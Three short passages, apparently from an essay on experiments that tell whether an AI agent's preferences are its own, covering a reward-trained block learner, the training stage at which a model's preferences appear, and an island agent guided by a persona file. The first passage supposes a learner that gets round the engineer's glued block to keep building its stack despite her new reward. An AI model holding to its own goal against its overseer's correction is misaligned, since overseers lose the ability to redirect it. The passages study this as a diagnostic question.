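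Suppose the block learner has earned rewards for putting red blocks on blue ones. The engineer tells it that she will now reward it only for clearing the table, and she glues down the blue block that it usually slides to the middle. If it wanted red on blue only for the reward, it will start clearing the table. If it is acting from habit, it will keep pushing the glued block. If it wants red on blue for its own sake, it will find another way to build the stack, even though this means giving up the reward.

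To trace the source of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found, researchers would need to offer a model the same choices at each stage of its training. If the preference for reflective questions appears before the model is trained as an assistant, it probably comes from the text used in earlier training. If it appears later, researchers could change one reward at a time in new training runs to see which one produces it.

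The island agent may have drawn figures only because a file described it as curious. To find out, researchers could change the file to describe the agent as fond of tidiness, but leave its notes unchanged. If the agent stops drawing and puts the blocks away, drawing was probably a way of being curious. If it arranges the blocks into another sailboat, the aim no longer depends on the original description. The agent starts each hour with no memory of the island except its notes, most of which it wrote itself, so the aim would have to come from those notes or from the model's training.
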